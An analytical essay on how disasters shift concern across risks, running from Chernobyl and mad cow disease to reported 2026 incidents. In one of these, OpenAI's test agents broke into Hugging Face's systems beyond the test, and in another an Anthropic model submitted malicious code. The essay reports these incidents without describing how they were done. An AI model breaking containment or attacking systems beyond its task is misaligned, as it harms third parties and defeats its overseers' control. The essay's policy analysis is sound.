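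Switzerland also decided to phase out nuclear power, but other governments learned a narrower lesson. Members of the United Nations-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) jointly responded with a non-binding action plan on nuclear safety.

### Two treaties that stayed in their domain

Chernobyl led to firmer commitments. After a reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. At the time, no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. By the end of September, the IAEA's members had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring early notification of an accident and one on helping the affected country. The newsletter The Option Space attributes the speed to the IAEA, which already had the experts and treaty lawyers and already included the Soviet Union as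 a member.

The lessons of Chernobyl mostly stayed within the nuclear field. The notification convention adopted after the accident requires governments to report accidents at reactors and other civilian facilities. It leaves accidents with nuclear weapons to their discretion, though the main nuclear powers said they would report those too. Neighbouring countries equally deserve a warning of a leak from a biological laboratory, but the convention does not cover such leaks. The industry's response was also limited to nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and after Chernobyl, reactor operators around the world copied it.

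### Did Chernobyl change Soviet thinking about nuclear war?

The boldest claim of spillover from Chernobyl is that it turned Soviet leaders against nuclear weapons. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Twenty years after Chernobyl, Gorbachev (2006) wrote that it had "opened my eyes like nothing else", and that a single SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

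But Gorbachev's own dates don't support the strongest version of this. The same article rejects the idea that the cost of the clean-up ended the arms race, and points to a declaration of 15 January 1986, three months before the accident, that proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Gorbachev (2007) dated the start of the road to disarmament even earlier, to the Geneva summit of November 1985, where he and President Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

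*Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, by the historian Vladislav Zubok, shows that even this wasn't new in Moscow. Members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. The head of the General Staff and a senior diplomat came up with the January plan and talked Gorbachev into it. Gorbachev also had a practical motive, because reforming the economy meant spending less on weapons.

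Records made at the time support more modest conclusions than the memoirs. In Politburo notes taken on 5 June 1986 by Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, Gorbachev complains that officials are already getting used to the disaster and says that the leadership is responsible "to the entire world". In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, from 3 July, Gorbachev asks who allowed nuclear power stations in densely populated areas, and says that neither civil defence nor the medical services were ready. Soviet civil defence existed largely for nuclear war. If it couldn't cope with one burning reactor, it couldn't have coped with a war, and Gorbachev may well have drawn that conclusion. But the complaints in the notes are about reactors and emergency services, not nuclear war.

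In a television address about the accident on 14 May 1986, Gorbachev compared it with the far greater horror of nuclear war and extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, so he didn't first make the link decades later. But he also had a strong reason to change the subject, because foreign governments were furious about Soviet secrecy, and the pause had begun the previous July, before the accident.

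The memoirs need particular care when the author's reputation is at stake. Gorbachev wrote in a 2006 article that the leadership had nothing to hide and simply lacked information. But the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, released *Top Secret Chernobyl* to expose the lies and secrecy around the disaster. Since Gorbachev remembers the cover-up so generously, he may also remember his change of heart as more sudden than it was.

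Zubok still thinks the accident mattered. The leadership let the Soviet media debate nuclear dangers seriously for the first time, and Gorbachev used the disaster to attack the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. He also became determined to get a quick agreement with the United States. In talks in Stockholm that summer, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in arms control for the first time, and at the Reykjavik summit in October Gorbachev offered to halve its intercontinental missiles. But while preparing for Reykjavik he told colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race because the economy was "at the limit". Conversations with Western leaders and scientists were also pushing him towards an agreement.

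Chernobyl most likely sped up Gorbachev's existing disarmament policy and gave him an argument that was awkward for his generals to answer. That is spillover, but much less than converting him to disarmament, and the records can't show how much slower disarmament would have been without the accident.

### Mad cow disease and genetically modified food

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new, fatal brain disease, most likely from eating beef infected with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. BSE had been spreading through British herds for a decade, and ministers had insisted throughout that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of cameras.

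American soya beans genetically modified (GM) to survive weedkiller reached European ports a few months after the announcement. Protests followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

American rules on health and environmental risks were usually stricter than European ones until about 1990, when the positions reversed. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel attributes the reversal to public pressure, the preferences of those in office, and changes in how officials treated scientific uncertainty. BSE is relevant to the first and last of these. Voters who had been told that beef was safe were unlikely to believe the same authorities about modified soya. Officials had waited for proof of harm and been disastrously wrong, which made it easier to argue for restricting a product before anyone could prove it dangerous. Americans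 had no comparable scandal and ate GM food with little protest.

The timing fits, but several other things could have produced the same result:

- European governments were wary beforehand. The European Community had passed special rules for GM organisms in 1990 and had banned beef from hormone-treated cattle in the 1980s.
- Farmers and food companies in Europe had less to gain from GM crops than American exporters did, and the crops offered shoppers nothing they could taste or save money on.
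- Green parties entered the French government in 1997 and the German one in 1998.
- Environmental groups campaigned hard, and early in 1999 British newspapers took up a scientist's disputed claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats.

British shoppers' behaviour fits Vogel's argument poorly. From February 1996 two supermarket chains sold tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified, and it sold well for about two years after the BSE announcement. Demand collapsed around the time of the potato story. Lost trust may have made people more willing to believe that story, but it evidently didn't put them off the purée by itself.

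Comparing countries doesn't support Vogel's argument much either. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its government wasn't among the five that declared in 1999 that they would block new GM approvals. Austria, where about 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM food in 1997, had found no infected cows by then. The best reply is that the scandal discredited the European authorities as well as the British ones, so trust fell everywhere. This is plausible but hard to test.

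Opinion on medicine supports Vogel more clearly. European surveys in the late 1990s found falling support for GM food, while most people continued to approve of using the same techniques to make medicines. A general fear of genetic engineering should have reduced support for both. Part of the reason is that a sick person has more to gain from a drug than from a cheaper soya bean, but the difference also fits a loss of trust specific to food and its regulators.

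The best-documented spillover from BSE was the creation of new food safety agencies. Britain opened an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000, and the European Union created its own food safety authority in 2002. Both covered every kind of food, including GM food. Other scandals contributed, such as dioxin in Belgian animal feed in 1999, but BSE had done most to convince politicians that the same ministry shouldn't both promote farming and regulate food safety.

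### What the affected risks had in common

In each case the effects were strongest on risks that had something in common with the original disaster. Fear of reactors spread to the environment and the climate but not to crime or jobs. Chernobyl affected the debate about nuclear weapons, which also spread radioactive contamination. BSE affected other foods under the same regulators. The common feature can also be mainly a matter of perception. Goebel and colleagues cite research by Schüller, who found that Germans' attitudes to immigration became more negative after 9/11.

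Germany's nuclear policy also fits the idea that a disaster in one domain may do little to raise concern about another. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The disaster was a clear warning about complex technology and confident engineers, but five months later Germany extended the lives of its reactors. It reversed that decision only after the Fukushima nuclear accident, even though the German reactors had not changed.

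The idea is easy to fit to events afterwards, because any two risks have something in common. It also conflicts with Johnson and Tversky's experiment, where similarity made little difference, although a mood that lasts an afternoon may affect people differently from distrust that lasts years. For a fair test, researchers would have to write down, before the next disaster, which risks share a regulator, a technology or a reputation.

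In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) collect ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they explain that they studied cases in which new regulation typically followed, because they wanted to know how this happens rather than whether it does. The cases therefore can't show how often disasters change the rules. They also focus on regulation within each domain, so they provide little evidence on whether an oil spill affects the rules for banks.

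Their counterexamples are more useful here. By their account, Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings did not lead to significant regulatory change, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis. If a disaster can leave the rules unchanged in its own domain, where the regulator and the technology are the same, then the features it shares with another domain can't be enough to change the rules there, and at most make spillover possible.

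Balleisen and colleagues also consider how governments could prepare to learn from crises, for example by creating permanent expert bodies to investigate causes and recommend reforms. Such a body could influence which risks officials see as related. German politicians concluded from Fukushima that reactors were too dangerous. A 2012 inquiry by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Unlike the German conclusion, this finding applies beyond nuclear power, to any industry that has grown too close to its regulator.

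## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and the break-in was not part of the test. According to Senate testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

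Other incidents came to light later. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

These events were far smaller than Chernobyl or COVID-19. But the Hugging Face break-in was sudden and showed that worse harm was possible, so it met much of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Concern could have stayed on cybersecurity, spread to losing control of AI, or reached other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

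### The response from July to December

Politicians and researchers reacted within days. By 22 July there were calls for new regulation and for different ways of testing the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*). By the next day the White House was following the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

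OpenAI made the most burdensome early changes. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains such models without live internet access. The pauses were short and voluntary, but OpenAI lost time in a race with its rivals.

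In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for internal messages and technical details by 1 October, and accused the company of leaving important facts out of its report on the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed account.

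Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, titled "Rogue AI", on 30 September. Altman had declined to testify.

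The European Commission moved more slowly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

The incident drew a lot of official attention in five months but led to no federal law. One may still follow, since laws usually take much longer than hearings.

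### From hacking to loss of control

Hawley's inquiry covered more than the hack from the start. In his letter to Altman, he promised to examine the incident "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". He also asked what would happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and who would be liable.

The hearing covered a similar range. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for damage whether or not it was careless. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests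 AI models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Witnesses also discussed AI systems that take over the work of building better AI.

Senators then argued mostly about China. Gary Peters, who co-sponsored the 2022 law on catastrophic risk, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't slow down too. Joni Ernst agreed that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let autonomous agents operate freely. Concern about loss of control had reached the Senate, but it competed there with an older concern about national security.

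It's hard to say how much of this widening came from the hack. In the same week as Hawley's letter, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley cited the warnings in the letter, and they would have given him a reason to ask about extinction even if no agent had ever attacked anything.

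### What the polls can show

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival before and after July. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Earlier in 2026, it asked a similar question about technology in general. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a poll that came after the incident, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September.

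| When | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Early 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
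| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The table can't show that fear of extinction jumped after July, even though the later figures are higher, because the questions differ too much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would not call it likely, but might well be "somewhat concerned" that AI *could* threaten human survival. Headlines make the comparison harder. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) seems to describe the same poll as Common Dreams, and according to its summary about two-thirds of people saw a "moderate risk", which is milder than fear.

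Polls that repeat the same question allow a more useful comparison, and they show less change. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. The pollster describes this as little changed from its March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is evidence against a large general turn against AI after the hack, although people could easily have become more afraid of rogue agents without expecting AI to do more harm in their own daily lives.

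Worry about extinction was also rising well before July 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had grown since March 2025. You would therefore expect a higher figure in September 2026 even without any incident, and only an unusually steep rise would suggest that the hack added to the worry.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. Two months earlier, autonomous agents had broken into a company. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so the 33% may be a large increase. But most people evidently hadn't concluded from the summer's news that autonomous agents were the main danger.

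Opinion on the speed of AI development is just as ambiguous. In January 2026 a Fox News poll found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in May. In October a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, put it at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The fall from May to October doesn't show that Americans became more relaxed after the hack, because the pollsters used different samples and answer options, which can easily move a result by seven points.

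### Worry without priority

Before the incident, most Americans who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity did not treat it as a political priority. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two, so only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked it that high. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, compared with 93% for the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

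In late October, AI was still not among voters' top priorities, which were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to a Gallup poll (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). AI may have risen among the lower-ranked issues, but this poll used a different question from Jain's, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show whether it had.

Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem would allow a better comparison because its wording stays the same, and Zhu's equation describes this kind of answer. But it measures concern about rare disasters poorly because so few people name them. If 10 of 1,000 people (1%) name pandemics in June and five of them switch to AI in August, the share halves, but chance alone could easily produce a change of five people.

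### Other reasons to worry in 2026

Several things besides the hack could have raised concern about AI that autumn, including warnings from people inside the industry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to a week of such warnings. Persuasion alone can also move opinion, as a survey of the audience at a March 2026 talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, showed. Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin matched 89 people's answers from before and after the talk (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

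That audience had chosen to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the public. Still, the effect appeared within about an hour, without any incident.

Some of the change in people's answers probably reflects what each party's voters were hearing from their own side in an election year. Politicians of both parties took up the issue of AI risk, and Democrats won Congress in November (YouGov, 2026). In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the hack had frightened people regardless of politics, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless something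 else reassured them. Most of the liberal rise may also have come before July, since the surveys were three years apart. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Disputes over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, gave people a separate reason to dislike AI. In an early 2026 survey described by RealClearPolling, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Someone who blames AI for their electricity bill may tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having heard of Hugging Face.

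AI also improved quickly, and criminals used it. Gaudette told senators that AI was not inventing new attacks on industrial systems so much as "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Someone whose hospital or employer lost its computers to criminals that autumn would have had good reason to fear AI-assisted hacking, which is different from fearing an AI agent that nobody controls. Pollsters who ask only about "AI risks" can't tell which of these people fear.

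The best-timed baseline is Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed American adults from 22 to 28 June, only weeks before the attack, and found that young adults in particular had grown wary of AI and its effect on jobs. Pew runs a standing panel, so it could ask the same people the same questions again. A repeat survey couldn't separate the effect of the hack from the effects of the resignations and the election, but it would rule out changes in wording as the reason for any change in answers.

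### Pandemics, nuclear war and money

Nothing published so far shows whether the incidents changed concern about risks outside AI. The closest thing to a baseline is YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% chose a pandemic. There is no clear sign that YouGov has repeated the question since July 2026.

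A repeat would also be hard to interpret, because people can choose only three causes. Someone who added AI after the hack might have to drop pandemics, even if they feared them as much as before. A British tracker has the same limit. The share of Britons who chose robots or AI was 5% in 2016, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise of ten points after ChatGPT arrived. YouGov's April 2023 survey suits this purpose better because it asked about each possible cause separately. At least four other causes worried more Americans than AI did. Asking those questions again would show whether fear of pandemics rose, fell or stayed the same.

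The Iran war would complicate any such comparison. A rise in worry about nuclear war in the second half of 2026 could come from the fighting, from fear spread by the AI news, or from both. Worry about pandemics would be a clearer test.

There also seems to be no published count like MeCCO's that compares news coverage of AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons around July 2026. Researchers could still make one from newspaper archives.

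Hawley's subcommittee normally deals with matters such as disaster management, so its hearing on AI may have taken a day from another subject. Anyone can check whether it did once the Policy Agendas Project has coded the year's hearings, but a single hearing is not enough to establish displacement.

There is no public evidence that money or staff moved to AI from other catastrophic risks. The federal financial year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so spending figures for the first full year after the incident don't exist yet. Private money could move faster. A few foundations fund work on both AI and engineered pandemics and could shift grants between them, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

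Some spending prompted by the hack could help against other dangers. Gaudette said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks. A water company that hires people to monitor its network because of rogue AI agents is also safer from criminals and hostile governments, though not from a pandemic.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

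An older dispute about AI is whether attention to one of its risks displaces attention to the others. Fear of extinction from AI drew wide attention in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and an open letter soon called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

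Critics answered that fear of an AI catastrophe was pulling attention away from harm AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the fear a "ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. The researcher Deborah Raji argued that science fiction was distracting people from things they could start fixing immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". According to a *Nature* editorial, talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies and gets in the way of regulating what they do now.

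Blake Richards and three co-authors, writing in the magazine *Noema*, gave the clearest account of how the distraction would work. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic risk can draw a whole society's attention at once. They expected the focus on extinction to distract from problems beyond AI too, including climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts.

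Even if attention is limited, attention to extinction need not come at the expense of attention to bias; it could displace attention to sport or tax policy instead. People who start paying attention to AI for any reason may also notice its other faults, much as stories about one environmental issue on Swedish television coincided with more stories about others. Which of these happened is an empirical question, but in 2023 most people on both sides asserted an answer without evidence.

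Laws and official plans from 2023 give the critics little support. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is a better example for the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that an international summit should concentrate on risks that cross borders, and that national governments could handle bias better.

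Google searches allow a rough statistical test. General excitement about AI raises interest in both extinction and present harms, so comparing the two requires holding it constant. In data starting in January 2022, the middle column below shows how much searches for each subject changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about extinction. The right-hand column shows the unadjusted change in interest from the months between ChatGPT's release and spring 2023 to the months after. Both columns are in standard deviations.

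| Search subject | Change linked to interest in extinction (95% interval) | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |

Searches for extinction seem to have slightly reduced searches about copyright and, to a smaller extent, AI ethics, and may have increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Interest in copyright and AI ethics still ended well above where it started. The estimates assume that nothing else drove interest in two of these subjects together, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news. A copyright lawsuit, for example, has its own timetable. Even so, the estimates make a large distraction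 effect unlikely.

Funding data suggest the same conclusion. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 570,000 dollars over five years in 2021, and 1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from 333,000 dollars a year to 550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than 200 million dollars for such work. Grants take many months to arrange, though, so those of August 2023 may have been decided before extinction became a popular subject. These are also only a handful of grants to well-known groups, so they wouldn't show whether small charities lost funding.

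President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so the broadest American policy on present harms ended because of an election, not fear of extinction. Public worry about those harms has kept growing. The share of workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30 (Gallup, 2026).

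Americans also still worry more about present harms than about human extinction. In YouGov's survey from earlier in 2026, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, twice the share concerned that it would end the human race. In September, after the hack, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were hopeful about AI's contribution to science and concerned about jobs, and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

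These rises in worry are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the critics' claim. They fit the results of the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. But they don't prove that the two kinds of concern reinforce each other, since better AI gives people more reason for both.

The Hugging Face incident may have eased the quarrel, because it was both a present harm with an actual victim and an example of the loss of control that the other camp fears. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that mostly works on voting, courts and government power, responded with *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urges Congress to look for systemic failures with a view to regulation. Strict liability would also suit both camps, since a company that must pay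 for any damage has a reason to prevent both small and large hacks.

The polls can't measure legislative attention and resources, which are what Buolamwini named. A fair test would count the hearings, bills and grants that dealt with bias, privacy and jobs in the year before July 2026 and the year after. The second year won't end until the summer of 2027.

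## What the evidence implies for the timing of AI governance

The Hugging Face break-in had not led to a federal law by early December 2026. People who want stronger AI rules disagree about whether a worse incident would change that, and about what to do in the meantime.

### Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

Many specialists expect serious AI rules only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue this about international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. The United States and China each want to stay ahead, most other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it, and no international body can overrule them. A crisis could make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating. Wilkinson and colleagues don't hope for a crisis, but they want governments to have treaties drafted when one comes, because the chance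 to adopt them passes once attention moves on or a new crisis begins.

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, applies the same idea to Congress. In 2008 Congress passed a rescue for the banks within days, on terms built around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had written months earlier. After hackers got into government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. It drew heavily on the work of an official commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the hack became public. These examples show that a ready draft can help, but not how often, since drafts that nobody used leave little trace. As gabsherm concedes, the laws also grew out of relationships inside government, so they are weaker evidence about what outside campaigners can achieve.

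Some campaigners reply that people learn little from a disaster if they lack the ideas to interpret it. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid cuts power to a city during a heatwave, and several hundred people die. The first reports attribute the deaths to the heat, later ones to a software update, and the grid company blames a contractor. By the time investigators identify the AI system as the cause, most people have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story. On this view, campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand, which is the same work they would do if no disaster came.

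Quinnipiac's September poll, in which more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents, fits this view. But some events need little explaining to cause fear, as when Europeans feared the fallout from Chernobyl without having to understand reactors.

Others argue that politicians will act without a disaster once they understand that an AI catastrophe could kill them too. They note that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but the American government responded to the physicists' warnings by building the bomb. The treaties on Antarctica and outer space are better examples, because governments negotiated both before any major disaster in either place.

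Recent AI policy also gives this view some support. California and New York passed their AI safety laws before July 2026. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of weaknesses in the software that runs the internet (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). In June the Trump administration, which had promised to strip back AI oversight, set up the first federal review of the most advanced models (Liu, 2026, Federation of American Scientists). The review is voluntary, so the demonstration changed a reluctant government's policy only a little.

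A warning shot might also come too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that later decide to restrain AI could find they no longer can. Powerful chips may spread to too many places to track, better algorithms may reduce the need for them, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it. Because nobody can tell when the point of no return will come, Barnett recommends acting early to keep the option open. The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require predicting a disaster, though it relies heavily on Barnett's judgement that the early measures would cost relatively little.

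*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a more worrying possibility, that a warning shot speeds up development. In the paper, a disaster harms the winner and the loser of an AI race alike. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two countries are racing, and each believes that its own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to each country, each expects to lose 10 units if it wins the race and 20 if it loses, so winning saves it 10. If a warning shot then convinces both that the damage would be 200 units, winning saves 20, and both have more reason to hurry. If each thought the two systems equally dangerous, the warning shot would not change its incentive to win.

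The model assumes that somebody will finish the race. A warning shot could still slow the race if it were severe enough for governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the damage they cause. OpenAI paused some of its training twice after the break-in, but for two weeks at most, which is too short to be much evidence against the model.

### Five conditions for an agreement

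The Option Space compared past warning shots to see which of them led to international agreements. It found that agreements were more likely when five conditions already held:

- A trusted institution with technical expertise could bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm was clear.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments had compatible interests.
- Somebody had a workable solution ready.

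| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty, though the IAEA began voluntary safety reviews | The accident did no harm abroad |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals were ready |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within months | The IAEA could draft them quickly |
| SARS, 2003 | Stronger rules on reporting outbreaks | Governments revised existing regulations |
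| Ebola, 2014 | No new binding agreement | Calls for better coordination had little effect |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States | Governments disputed the virus's origin |

The ozone case is the best argument for preparation. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but industry held off regulation for ten years. When researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so it stopped opposing a ban. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty. Without the substitutes, the same discovery might have led to another decade of lobbying.

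*The Option Space* chose well-documented cases that writers on AI governance often mention and that had different outcomes. Including failures was a good decision, since successful treaties alone couldn't show what was missing elsewhere. But often-mentioned cases are a biased sample. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so the two reactor accidents among the six events are unsurprising. Three more are epidemics, all of which involved the World Health Organization.

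Six events are also too few to test five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and several explanations would fit the same six results. "Compatible interests" is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because a treaty makes it look as though the governments' interests matched all along. The Option Space presents the conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

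A disaster left out of the comparison is a fairer test of the five conditions. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues estimated that it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The harm crossed borders and Microsoft had already released a fix, but no international body had authority over such attacks. Very little international governance followed, which fits the five conditions.

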